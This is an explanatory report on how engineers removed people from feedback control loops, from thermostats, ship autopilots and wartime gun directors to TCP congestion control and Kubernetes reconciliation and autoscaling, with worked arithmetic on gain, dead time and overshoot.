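# Removing humans from feedback control loops: the engineering aim and its limits in software

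## Feedback loops and the places a person can occupy in them

A feedback loop measures a system's output, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A person can carry out these steps by hand. For example, a boiler attendant reads a pressure gauge, sees that the pressure is too low and opens a valve. Control engineers have long built devices, such as the steam-engine governor, that measure and adjust automatically. Software companies adopted the same aim for groups of servers. They first used fixed rules, in systems such as Kubernetes, and now also use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses successive actions and carries them out through tools.

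This is usually called "taking the human out of the loop", but the phrase is imprecise. A person can leave a loop in more than one way, and someone who leaves one loop often becomes part of another.

### The parts of a loop

The standard teaching example is a household furnace with a thermostat. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, uses it to name the parts of a feedback loop. The plant is the thing under control, here the house. A sensor measures its temperature. The setpoint is the temperature the householder wants, and the error is the setpoint minus the reading. The controller turns the error into a command, which the actuator, here the furnace, carries out. (The textbook counts the actuator as part of the plant, but the loop works the same way.) The thermostat contains both the sensor and the controller. Heat leaking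 out through the walls and roof is a disturbance, the engineering term for an outside influence on the plant.

In the textbook's example, it is 50°F outside, the thermostat holds the house at 55°F overnight, and the setpoint jumps to 65°F at 6 a.m. The remaining numbers are invented to make the cycle easier to follow. The furnace adds 10.5°F an hour while it burns, and each hour the house loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The thermostat opens the gas valve at 64°F and closes it at 66°F.

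At 6:00 the error is 10 degrees and the valve opens. The house warms at about 10 degrees an hour, slowing a little as it loses more heat, and reaches 66°F at about 7:10. The error is now minus 1, so the valve closes. With the furnace off, the house takes 80 minutes to cool to 64°F, and the valve opens again at 8:30. The furnace burns for thirteen minutes to bring the room back to 66°F, then stays off until just after 10:00, and the cycle repeats through the day. If someone leaves a door open, the room cools faster and the valve opens sooner. The thermostat needs no information about the door because it only has to measure the temperature.

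Strictly speaking, a feedback loop holds only its sensor's reading steady. One of the textbook's authors put new ovens against the wall that holds his thermostat, and now his study gets too cold whenever dinner is baking. Pearson's chapter also retells an old story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The textbook's moral is that automatic control is sometimes better than manual, but an automatic controller with a badly placed sensor makes much the same mistake as the worker, as happened with the ovens.

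### Open and closed loops

A boiler on a timer burns for an hour however warm the building is. This is open-loop control, in which the controller acts without measuring the result. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes it as making a plan and executing it. In a closed loop, the controller measures the result and uses it to determine the next action.

Pearson's chapter compares the two on a car's cruise control, ignoring for simplicity how long the car takes to respond. One degree of throttle is worth 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade costs 5 mph. With *u* for the throttle angle, *w* for the grade in per cent and *y* for the speed:

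*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*

An open-loop controller with a target of 65 mph divides the target by ten and holds the throttle at 6.5 degrees. The car goes 65 mph on a flat road, but only 60 on a 1% grade and 55 on a 2% grade, because the throttle stays fixed.

The closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and gives ten degrees of throttle for every 1 mph of error, so *u* = 10(65 − *y*). Substituting this into the first equation gives:

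101*y* = 6500 − 5*w*

The car now does 64.36 mph on the flat and 64.31 mph on the 1% grade, so the hill slows it by 0.05 mph instead of 5 mph. But on level ground the car runs about 0.64 mph below the target, because this controller produces throttle only when there is some error to multiply. Engineers commonly compensate by setting the target slightly high.

A plan would be enough to control a plant if the designer's model of it were perfect and nothing disturbed it. Veness gives the example of an electric motor in *Control System Basics*, a guide for robotics-competition teams. The designer can calculate the motor's speed from the voltage, but the real speed drifts from the calculated one when someone adds a load or the voltage sags elsewhere in the circuit. Detecting the drift requires measuring the speed.

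An open-loop machine still leaves a person in the feedback loop. If a boiler runs on a timer, the householder still has to notice that the room is cold and change the timer. She is the sensor and the controller, and the machine has taken over only the burning of fuel.

### Why corrections overshoot

Feedback can also make things worse. A controller that works from an old reading keeps pushing after the error has gone, which drives the plant past the target. The error then has the opposite sign, and the controller again responds late and pushes too far the other way. A correction that is too strong has the same effect even when the readings are not delayed. It drives the plant past the target, and the next correction drives it too far back.

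Simple arithmetic shows both effects in a room that is 10 degrees too cold and has a heating and cooling system that makes one correction an hour.

| Correction | Error at each successive hour (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Equal to the current error | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| One and a half times the current error | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 |
| Two and a half times the current error | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 |
| Equal to the error one hour ago | 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0 |

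In the last row, every correction would have been the right size an hour earlier, so the room swings forever between 10 degrees too cold and 10 degrees too hot. Engineers use the term "dead time" for the delay between a change in the plant and the first effect of the correction.

Delay and strength also increase each other's effects. If the thermostat in the earlier example uses readings that are 12 minutes old, the room peaks at 67.8°F instead of 66°F. With the same delay and a furnace twice as powerful, it peaks at 69.8°F.

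So a designer cannot simply turn up the strength of the correction, called the gain, until the errors vanish. A public-address system squeals when there is too much gain in the loop from loudspeaker to microphone to amplifier and back. Pearson's chapter says that much of feedback design consists of getting the gain as high as possible without making the loop unstable. A forecast helps the controller. Power stations know the daily cycle of electricity demand, so an engineer can feed the coming rise to the boiler controller before the steam pressure drops. Without a forecast, the textbook says, feedback is like driving in thick fog, with only the nearest stretch of road in view.

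### In, on and out of the loop

According to *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" is in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which describes a computer directing planes without the human controller. The phrase has since spread to weapons, cars and software, and its meaning has changed.

In the plainest sense of the term, a person is in the loop if the correction happens only when that person acts or approves it. A person on the loop watches a loop that acts by itself and can intervene. A person out of the loop neither watches nor can intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, makes nearly the same distinctions. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets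 and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it fires without any human input.

A person who is nominally on the loop may have very little control. Human Rights Watch counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. Its report cites the military writer Peter W. Singer on an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The system's operator has about half a second to override it.

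Researchers on driving use the words differently. Merat and colleagues, a group from universities, carmakers and research institutes on three continents, disagreed among themselves about what "the loop" was. They settled on two tests: whether the driver physically controls the car, and whether the driver is monitoring the situation. A driver who passes both is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on it. A driver who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues also treat these three states as points on a continuum. In the plainer sense, which concerns who can make things happen, a daydreaming driver with his hands on the wheel is still in the loop, since no correction happens without him. The rest of this report uses the plain sense and treats attention as a separate question.

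A person can be part of a feedback loop without deciding what it does. *Human-in-the-loop model predictive control of an irrigation canal* (van Overloop, Maestre and colleagues, 2015) describes a canal where an algorithm chooses the control actions, while human operators take the measurements and carry out those actions. The operators are the system's sensors and actuators, and the loop cannot run without them.

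### Three jobs a person can lose

People's roles in a feedback loop differ by task as well as by position. Correcting means turning an error into an action. Supervising means watching whether the loop works and stepping in when it does not. Goal-setting means choosing the setpoint and, in more complicated systems, the rules and limits within which the controller acts.

| Case | Who corrects | Who supervises | Who sets the goal |
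|---|---|---|---|
| Car without cruise control | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Cruise control (speed only) | Machine | Driver | Driver |
| Furnace with a plain thermostat | Machine | Nobody, until the house feels cold | Householder |
| Furnace with a learning thermostat | Machine | Nobody, until the house feels cold | Machine, from the householder's habits |

Learning thermostats are ordinary consumer products. Pearson's chapter describes models that use a motion detector to learn when people come and go, and work out from that pattern what temperature the house should be at each hour. The householder can still overrule the schedule, and the device serves her comfort, so it has taken over only part of setting the goal.

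Complete removal means that people lose all three jobs, but hardly anyone is arguing about that. Most disputes concern one job at a time. Programmers who insist on inspecting each line that an AI agent writes want to keep doing some of the correcting. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that a commander would still choose to deploy, because nobody would approve or effectively supervise each decision to fire. Two people can therefore both favour "human control" but disagree about whether a machine is acceptable, because they want people to keep different jobs.

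### Inner and outer loops

The householder who bought a thermostat no longer corrects the temperature herself, but she does open the gas bill at the end of the month. It comes to $180 instead of the $150 she had meant to spend, so she turns the thermostat down from 65°F to 62.5°F. If it stays at 50°F outside, the gap between indoors and outdoors shrinks from 15 degrees to 12.5, the heat loss falls by a sixth, and the next bill comes to about $150.

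She has just closed a second feedback loop. The bill is its sensor, her budget is its setpoint, she is its controller, and the house and thermostat together are its plant. Engineers call this an outer loop, meaning a slower loop that adjusts the setpoint or rules of a faster one. The thermostat's inner loop runs over minutes, while hers runs over months. Buying the thermostat took her out of the inner loop but left her in the outer one, where she has less to do.

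Driving has the same structure with more layers. Merat and colleagues describe an innermost loop of steering, braking and accelerating that runs in milliseconds to seconds, a middle loop of manoeuvres such as lane changes that takes seconds to minutes, and an outermost loop of navigation that takes minutes to hours. Cruise control takes over part of the innermost loop and leaves the rest to the driver. The layers affect one another, since how a driver steers affects which hazards come up, and the choice of route affects when to change lanes.

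In software, the move outwards has become a deliberate way of working. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and revise the ideas, from a "how loop", which produces the code. An AI agent can run the how loop. When its output is bad, a person in the loop repairs it, while a person "on the loop", in Morris's usage, changes the specifications, checks and guidance that produced it. In the terms used here, Morris's person on the loop is in an outer loop, whereas Human Rights Watch uses the phrase for a weapons operator who watches and can veto the weapon's actions.

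The phrase "in the loop" therefore means little unless the loop is specified. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, also points out that "loop" can refer to anything from high-level strategy to split-second operation, and that a claim about human involvement can mislead if it doesn't specify which.

The outer loop can be automated too. Morris describes agents that review their own results and recommend changes to the specifications and checks. People approve these recommendations one by one at first, and later let those with high enough scores through automatically. He suspects that for common, standard work this may end up looking a lot like having no human in the loop. He still expects people to run the why loop, because they want what it produces.

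Views on how far to remove people from control loops fall broadly into three groups. One is that a machine should replace the person wherever it can close the loop. Another is that machines will do the correcting, but a human supervisor should watch and be able to step in. The third is that people should keep some control on grounds of responsibility, however well the machine performs.

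## Why control engineers replaced the human operator

Some engineers want a machine to replace the human operator wherever it can close the loop, because people react slowly, correct inconsistently, get tired and have to be paid. Some plants also go out of control faster than anyone can respond. On this view, the operator is a component that the designer should replace as soon as a better one exists.

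Electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car, illustrates the argument from speed. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Active Safety Control for Automobiles*, every 10 to 20 milliseconds the system compares the car's turning rate with the rate expected from its steering angle and speed, then brakes individual wheels to correct any difference. A driver has one brake pedal, so even one with fast enough reactions could not do this. The same document cites European cost-benefit analyses in which each euro spent on the system saves €2.80 to €4.40 by preventing accidents.

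Endurance mattered more in early aviation. In the 1920s Lufthansa flew regularly to Moscow, London, Paris and Rome, and wanted to keep its schedules in all weather. Its pilots therefore had to fly on instruments, which Åström calls tedious in *Ships and Aerospace*, and the airline wanted a device to hold the aircraft's direction.

### Watt's governor

The centrifugal governor originated in flour milling. Millstones tend to move apart as they speed up, which makes the flour worse. Eighteenth-century inventors built devices that sensed the speed with a spinning pendulum and pressed the stones back together. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, saw one at the Albion Mill in London. By the end of the 1780s their firm had applied the idea to the steam engine. Boulton and Watt tried to keep it secret, but others were copying it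 by 1793.

The governor has two balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine. If the load drops, the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. If the load rises, the balls sink and the valve opens. Nobody has to stand at the valve and adjust it whenever the load changes.

The speed still drifted a little. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, gave the reason in one line of algebra. Let *V* be the intended speed, *P* the driving force, *R* the resistance of the load, and *F* the force that the regulator applies for each unit of excess speed. The engine settles where the regulator's force balances the surplus drive:

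speed = *V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*

So an engine with surplus drive runs slightly fast, for the same reason that the cruise control described earlier ran slightly slow. Maxwell classed Watt's device as a "moderator". He reserved the name "governor" for a device that keeps increasing the resistance while the engine is too fast, and so stops adjusting only when the speed is exactly *V*.

A governor of this stricter kind can overshoot. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin built one with an adjustable strength. Turning it up made the regulation faster and faster, until the governor broke into what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell worked out how to prevent this. Let *M* be the inertia of the machine, *B* the inertia of the governor's moving part, *Y* the viscous drag on that part, and *G* the braking force for each unit of its movement. Jenkin's governor is stable only if:

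(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*) × *Y* > *G*

A stronger brake therefore needs more drag, which Maxwell proposed adding by hanging a weight in a thick liquid. An engine still needs an attendant if its governor might start to oscillate out of control. Designers could use Maxwell's inequality to rule this out before the engine ran.

### Minorsky and the helmsman

Steering a large ship took more skill than holding an engine's speed. Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian naval engineer who emigrated to the United States in 1918, disagreed with the many people who thought that no machine could replace a helmsman's intuition. *L'ingénieur Nicolas Minorsky (1885–1970) et les mathématiques pour l'ingénierie navale* (Petitgirard, 2015) quotes his argument, from a 1922 paper, that accurate steering is a question of "suitable timing based on actual observation". A helmsman who cannot observe the ship's motion cannot steer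 accurately, whatever his intuition. The remaining problem was to work out how the rudder's timing should depend on what the helmsman, or an instrument, observes.

In 1916, while serving in the Russian Navy, Nicolas Minorsky measured how well people detect slow rotation by eye and compared them with the gyrometer, an instrument he had invented to measure rate of turn. Bennett (1984) describes these tests in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*. In *Automatic steering device*, a patent he applied for in 1918, Minorsky promised more accurate steering than a helmsman could manage. He wrote that the helmsman can see the ship's heading on the compass but does not notice her angular acceleration at all, though it reveals the forces acting on her at that moment.

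A device that steered by the compass alone would do worse than a good helmsman. A heavy ship keeps swinging after the rudder is turned, so the device would always correct too late and the ship would zigzag across its course. Experienced helmsmen avoid this by "meeting" the swing, which means applying opposite rudder before the ship is back on course.

Minorsky put the problem into an equation. For small deviations:

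*A*α″ + *B*α′ + *k*ρ = *D*

Here α is the angle between the ship's heading and its course, α′ is the ship's rate of turn, and α″ is its angular acceleration. The rudder angle is ρ, and *k* is the rudder's effectiveness. *A* is the ship's inertia, *B* the resistance to turning, and *D* the disturbing force of wind or waves.

If the rudder angle is proportional only to the deviation, so that ρ = *m*α, the swing dies away at a rate that depends on *B*/2*A*. In bigger ships *A* grows faster than *B*, so the swing lasts longer. This explained why simple steering devices had worked on small vessels and failed on large ones. Adding rudder in proportion to the rate of turn damps the swing, much as a helmsman does when he turns the rudder against it.

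A steady wind defeats even this arrangement. Like the cruise control on a hill, the device corrects only while there is an error, so the ship settles slightly off course. Minorsky's solution was to make the deviation control how fast the rudder moves, so that the rudder keeps moving until the deviation has gone. Written as a rudder angle, his rule is:

ρ = *m*∫α d*t* + *n*α + *p*α′

The integral adds up past deviations, *n*α is proportional to the present deviation, and *p*α′ is proportional to the rate of turn. Engineers now call this proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and it is still very widely used.

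Minorsky also analyzed the effect of delayed signals. If the signal for the present deviation lags by a short time *T*₂, one condition for stability is that *B* + *kp* − *knT*₂ stays above zero. The lag reduces the damping, so a longer lag calls for a gentler correction or a stronger response to the rate of turn.

Minorsky tested automatic steering on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923. The first version responded to the heading and the rate of turn, and the ship swung 2 degrees to either side of her course. He then added a response to angular acceleration, which he thought a helmsman could not notice. The rudder then moved by no more than 2 or 3 degrees, too little to register on the bridge indicator. The trial shows that a machine could steer a battleship well, but not how much better it was than the crew, because Bennett gives no comparable figures for a helmsman.

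The navy removed the gear anyway. Captain H. S. Howard later explained that the men at sea were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering". Petitgirard calls the obstacle psychological rather than technical, although Howard gave no reason for the opposition in the remark Petitgirard quotes. Bennett says the work stopped after the 1923 tests, but Petitgirard says the navy held further trials and gave up in 1930.

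Commercial shipping adopted automatic steering, mostly using a system made by the Sperry Company, an American manufacturer of gyroscopic instruments. The company's founder, Elmer Sperry, included in it an "anticipator" that copied how an experienced helmsman applies opposite rudder to check a ship's swing. One of the company's directors called the method "an unscientific dodge" and admitted he could not work out the mathematics. Minorsky analysed it in 1937 and found that it amounted to a response to angular acceleration.

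Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID controller*, estimates that manufacturers sold more than 75,000 automatic controllers in the United States between 1925 and 1935. Factory owners evidently thought automatic control was worth paying for, though sales figures don't measure how many operators it displaced.

### Gun-laying in the Second World War

Anti-aircraft gunnery gave operators much more to do than steering did. A shell takes seconds to reach an aircraft, so the crew had to aim where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. They had to find the aircraft, follow it, measure its range, calculate its future position, set the time on the shell's fuze and turn the gun. According to Bissell, a typical manual system had up to 14 operators.

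*Anti-aircraft fire control and the development of integrated systems at Sperry, 1925-40* (Mindell, 1995) describes electrical systems in which people, as well as feedback devices, closed control loops at every level. An operator might spend the whole engagement turning a handwheel to keep one pointer lined up with another.

During the war, engineers automated these jobs step by step. The M9 director, a Bell Labs computer, continuously calculated where the guns should point (Wikipedia, *M9 gun director*). Once its crew had found an aircraft, the SCR-584 radar could follow it automatically, and powered drives turned the guns. Proximity fuzes set off shells near their targets, so nobody had to set a time on each fuze. People still chose the target and gave the order to fire.

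The V-1 flying bombs that Germany launched at Britain and Belgium in 1944 were almost ideal targets for the system. They flew low and fast, which made them hard for radar to detect, but they had no pilots and followed a simple path that was easy to predict. The defenders shot down a large share of them. *制御技術の歴史* (2021), a Japanese essay on Mindell's history of control, retells the episode as a fight between two robots. A bomber crew could have changed course to make the prediction wrong, so the system probably performed better against the V-1 than it would have against crewed aircraft.

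Researchers also studied the operators who remained. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) describes how the American committee in charge of fire-control research awarded contracts for psychological models of human operators, as well as for directors and radar-controlled devices. The title comes from George Philbrick, one of the engineers involved, who wrote in 1945 that people "track" during every conscious moment, using each error as the information they need to remove it.

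### The operator's dead time

In Britain, the engineer Arnold Tustin studied gunners in the same period. He treated the operator as a controller and approximated the operator's behaviour with an equation that included a delay between seeing an error and acting on it. The American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues later developed this approach into the "crossover model".

People change how they control to suit the plant. If it responds sluggishly they anticipate, and if it responds at once they correct more gradually. As a result, the person and the plant together behave in much the same way across many different tasks, at least over the range of frequencies that decides whether the loop is stable. The combination reduces the error at a rate proportional to what the error was a moment ago:

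rate of change of error = −*w* × (error *T* seconds ago)

*T* is the dead time and *w* is the loop gain. If *w* is 2 per second, an error of 1 degree produces a correction of 2 degrees per second. Engineers call this an integrating loop because the corrections add up over time.

Dead time limits how large *w* can be. Suppose the error swings back and forth in a smooth wave with a frequency of *w* radians per second, where a full cycle is 2π radians. At this frequency, the crossover that gives the model its name, the loop returns a correction exactly as large as the error. The integrating action makes the correction lag by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2, and the dead time adds another *wT*. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, or π, the error has changed sign by the time the correction arrives. The correction then keeps the swing going instead of stopping it. The amount of lag still to spare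 is the phase margin:

phase margin = π − π/2 − *wT* = π/2 − *wT*

The loop is stable only if this is above zero, so *wT* must be less than π/2. Designers leave some room for error, and a margin of 45 degrees, or π/4, is a common choice. That gives:

*w* ≤ π/(4*T*)

A wave of frequency *w* has a period of 2π/*w*, so at this limit the period is 8*T*. A person's dead time is roughly a quarter of a second, which makes the period about 2 seconds. For a machine with a dead time of 10 milliseconds, the period is 80 milliseconds.

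The same model gives how much error remains when a steady oscillation disturbs a loop with a 45-degree phase margin. In the table, 100% means the error is as large as it would be without the controller.

| Period of the wobble, person (*T* = 0.25 s) | Period of the wobble, machine (*T* = 10 ms) | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 800 ms | 10% |
| 4 s | 160 ms | 54% |
| 2 s | 80 ms | 131% |
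| 1 s | 40 ms | 200% |
| 0.5 s | 20 ms | 97% |

A human operator removes most of a slow wobble. When the wobble has a period of 2 seconds, the operator makes it somewhat worse, and at 1 second he doubles it, because his corrections arrive half a cycle late. At half a second he has almost no effect, because the error reverses before much of a correction has built up. Stronger corrections don't help, because they reduce the phase margin. The automatic controller cuts the 1-second wobble to about 8% of its original size.

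These figures assume the controller only reacts. A person who recognises a regular rhythm can anticipate it and do better, so the limit applies mainly to disturbances they cannot foresee. It also applies to much slower work. For example, an on-call engineer who takes ten minutes to act on an alert from a failing server has an 8*T* of 80 minutes.

Dead time is more serious when the plant is unstable, meaning that uncorrected errors grow. If the deviation of an aircraft's nose doubles every tenth of a second, it grows almost sixfold in the quarter of a second before a pilot's correction takes effect, compared with about 7% in the 10 milliseconds a machine needs.

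*Overview of the Field*, a chapter from a report on the future of control engineering, starts with the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft, which was unstable and stayed up only because the pilot continuously adjusted its control surfaces. This was hard work, so designers made most later aircraft stable. The F-16, the B-2 and the experimental X-29, however, are so unstable that no pilot could steady them by hand, and they cannot fly without an automatic controller.

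### What the engineers left to people

The pilot of an F-16 still decides where to fly it, but the flight computer now makes the corrections. The dead time in human reactions alone justifies automating little more than that. A navigator who changes a ship's course every few hours loses nothing by taking an extra quarter of a second. In slow loops, the reasons for replacing the operator have to be cost, consistency and endurance.

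Minorsky's patent left several choices to the crew. They could give more weight to the compass in a rough sea and more to the gyrometer in calm weather. If they could tolerate some wandering, they could make the device less sensitive to spare the steering gear. For target practice, they could set it to full strength. The patent also had the device stop normal operation if the ship strayed too far off course. The crew had moved from the steering loop to an outer one, where they chose the course and how strongly the device corrected deviations from it.

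Pilots' power to intervene shrank as flight control systems improved. During the Second World War, designers began to install "stability augmentation systems", which made small automatic adjustments to an aircraft's behaviour so that it was easier to fly. Because the early ones were unreliable, designers let them use only a small part of the control surfaces' range, so that the pilot could always override them. *Overview of the Field* describes how digital computers and backup systems later made this precaution unnecessary. Most modern flight controls have no mechanical linkage to the pilot, and the chapter predicts that more aircraft will fly without a pilot on board. So at least some engineers wanted to automate more than the corrections, and kept the pilot's override only until they trusted the equipment.

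People still had to choose the goal, such as the ship's course, the engine's speed or the gunners' target, and a designer had to decide what the sensor would measure. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who worked on aiming guns during the war, later warned of the dangers of giving a machine the wrong goal.

Mindell came to doubt that automation ever simply replaces a human function with a machine. He had built control systems for undersea robots before writing his history, and he found that automation always brought unexpected benefits and drawbacks. One such drawback is that operators lose skill.

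Many control engineers now deliberately include people in the loops they design. *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* (Samad, 2023) sorts such designs into four templates. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Template | Where the person fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-plant | The person is part of what the machine controls | A patient whose blood sugar an automatic insulin pump regulates |
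| Human-in-the-controller | The person does some of the controlling | An operator who adjusts a chemical process using a computer's advice |
| Human–machine control symbiosis | Person and machine control the plant together | A driver steering while stability control brakes the wheels |
| Humans-in-multiagent-loops | Several people and machines respond to one another | Human drivers and self-driving cars at a junction |

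A designer who keeps a person in the loop needs to predict what that person will do. In *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Munir, Stankovic and colleagues name three challenges in designing such loops. They consider the most important to be working out how to build models of human behaviour into the formal methods of feedback control. The crossover model does this for someone keeping a pointer on a target, but it doesn't predict whether a supervisor will notice that the automatic system has gone wrong, or what the supervisor will do about it.

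## How software operations adopted the same aim

Operations is the work of keeping software running once its programmers have finished it. For a long time, people typed commands to start programs, give them enough memory and restart them when they crashed. Software engineers have since built feedback loops to do much of this work. An early loop, which controls internet traffic, didn't replace anybody, because no person could have done the job.

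### Congestion on the early internet

In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988) investigated why in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. Computers send data in packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. If no acknowledgement comes back in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. On a busy network the packet is often only late, so senders were repeating data that was still on its way and making the network busier.

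He and his colleague Mike Karels improved the timers and put a feedback loop in each sending computer. The sender keeps a "window", the number of packets it may have in transit at once. When a packet goes missing, the sender halves the window. While acknowledgements keep arriving, it adds one packet per round trip. A sender that loses a packet with a window of 16 therefore cuts it to 8 and needs eight round trips to get back to 16. (In practice it restarts from a single packet and doubles each round trip until it reaches 8.)

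The cut is much bigger than the increase because congestion feeds on itself. Jacobson modelled the queue in the network as:

*L*ᵢ = *N* + γ*L*ᵢ₋₁

*L*ᵢ is the average queue length in one interval, *N* is the new traffic, and γ is the effect of traffic left over from the previous interval, including the repeats it causes. If γ is above 1, the queue grows exponentially. Senders then have to cut back at least as fast, and repeatedly halving the window reduces it exponentially. Jacobson says it would be a mistake to grow the window exponentially too, because senders can fill a network quickly but it empties slowly, so the traffic would oscillate wildly.

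In a test of the loop, four pairs of computers each sent a megabyte over one shared link, starting three seconds apart. Without the new rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and one of the four transfers got less than a tenth of its fair share of the link. With the rule, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats. Total traffic swung up and down by smaller and smaller amounts for about 20 seconds, then settled at the link's capacity.

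That link carried about 50 packets a second, so about a dozen went by in the quarter of a second a person needs to react. People still chose the numbers in the rule. Jacobson called his own argument for halving "handwaving", and he thought that adding one packet per round trip was almost certainly too much.

### IBM's autonomic computing

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for even skilled people to install, tune and maintain. It wanted software to take over a system administrator's entire routine, a broader task than congestion control, which adjusts one number. IBM called this "autonomic computing", after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort.

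Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, set out how this would work. Each component, such as a database or a storage disk, gets an "autonomic manager" that repeats four steps:

1. Monitor: collect measurements from the component and its surroundings.
2. Analyse: work out whether something is wrong, and what.
3. Plan: choose a series of changes.
4. Execute: carry them out.

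The four steps share a store of knowledge, such as a record of which components depend on which. A thermostat hardly needs the two middle steps, because its error is a single number and it has only one thing to switch. A fault in a large computer system can have many causes, and the repair may take several actions in the right order.

Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version on its own. A diagnostic program then uses the log files and the dependencies between modules to work out which of the three caused the fault. It sends a report to a software developer, who still has to fix the module.

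*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* predicted that people would hand over the work gradually. Programs would first only collect information for administrators, then suggest actions, and later make the lower-level decisions themselves. People would make fewer decisions, mostly about goals. The paper was a research agenda and had no measurements to show that any of this saved work. Barrett, Maglio and Kandogan, also at IBM, studied administrators on the job and warned in *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* that managing complexity through automation could make systems harder to manage.

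### Google and repetitive work

Google calls the people who run its services site reliability engineers, and it wants them to spend their time on lasting improvements. *Eliminating Toil*, a chapter in Google's book on the practice, opens with the view of one of these engineers, Carla Geisser, that any need for an operator to touch a system in normal operation is a bug. She adds that what counts as normal changes as systems grow.

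Harvieux (2020), a Google engineer, quotes the book's definition of "toil": work that tends to be manual, repetitive, automatable and tactical, has no enduring value, and grows in proportion to the service. One of his examples is handling requests for a larger quota.

The last part of the definition is the economic argument for automation. Suppose ten engineers spend half their time on toil, which is equivalent to five full-time jobs. If the service grows fourfold and nothing else changes, toil grows to twenty full-time jobs, and the company needs forty engineers to keep the share at half. In a companion workbook, Google says it caps operational work at 50% of these engineers' time. Google also describes toil there as seemingly unavoidable for any team that runs a service, so the cap is meant to limit manual work rather than eliminate it.

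### When one of three replicas dies

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of servers, does much of this routine work through reconciliation loops. Each loop repeatedly compares a declared desired state with what is running and acts to correct any difference.

In *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes*, Arslan, an engineer at the database company PlanetScale, imagines running one database on three servers by hand and getting tired of night-time alerts. So he writes a short script that checks each server every five seconds, starts the database if it has stopped, and enlarges the disk if it is more than 80% full. The script is a crude controller, and Kubernetes does the same job with better tools.

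Suppose the desired state is three replicas, meaning three copies of the same program, and a server fails with one of them on it.

1. Kubernetes's records change when the lost replica disappears from them. This wakes the controller responsible for the group.
2. The controller receives only the name of the group, with no account of what happened. It looks up the desired number, three, and counts two.
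3. It creates a record for one more replica. It doesn't start anything itself.
4. Another program, the scheduler, finds a replica with no server. It rules out the servers that cannot run it, scores the rest and records its choice.
5. An agent on the chosen server, called the kubelet, finds a replica on its list that isn't running, and starts it.
6. The controller counts three on its next pass and does nothing.

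Arslan explains that skipping step 2 and having Kubernetes just notify the controller that one replica had died would be fragile. Suppose someone raises the desired number of replicas from one to three, and Kubernetes sends the controller the message "add two". If the message is lost, the group stays at one, and if it arrives twice, the group grows to five. A controller that compares the desired number with the current count works out the right change even if messages are lost or repeated. Arslan's own controllers also recheck everything about once a minute in case no message arrives.

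The loop can still overshoot if its reading is out of date. To save time, controllers usually count replicas in a local copy of Kubernetes's records, which lags slightly behind the originals. A controller that has just created the third replica may still count two and create a fourth. This is the same mistake as correcting a room's temperature from an hour-old reading. The controller can avoid it by keeping a record of the replicas it has created and waiting until they appear in its local copy. A simpler but slower remedy is to read the original records whenever a wrong count would do damage.

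### Choosing the number of replicas

In this example a person decided that there should be three replicas. Kubernetes can also adjust that number, using an autoscaler that applies one formula:

desired replicas = ceiling(current replicas × measured load / target load)

"Ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose four replicas are running at 90% of their processor capacity and the target is 60%. Then 4 × 90 / 60 = 6, so the autoscaler scales up to six. Spread across six replicas, the same work uses 60% of their capacity. If traffic then falls until the six are at 40%, the formula gives 6 × 40 / 60 = 4.

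The autoscaler is an outer loop that changes the desired number of replicas, and the reconciliation loop described above starts or stops replicas to match. The person who used to choose that number now chooses the target load.

The autoscaler avoids the small lasting error of the cruise control on a hill because each calculation starts from the current number of replicas, and that number keeps changing until the load is at the target or slightly under it. Maxwell would have called such a controller a governor. The load usually ends up a little under the target because the autoscaler rounds up to a whole number of replicas. With a 60% target, four replicas at 70% give a result of 4.67, so the autoscaler runs five, at 56%.

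The formula assumes that new replicas share the work equally and that the total work stays the same. Suppose every replica is busy retrying requests to an overloaded database. New replicas will retry too, so the load on each will stay at 90% however many there are. The formula then gives 6, 9, 14 and 21 replicas in turn, and each increase puts more strain on the database. Kubernetes lets the user set a maximum, which stops the growth but leaves the database overloaded.

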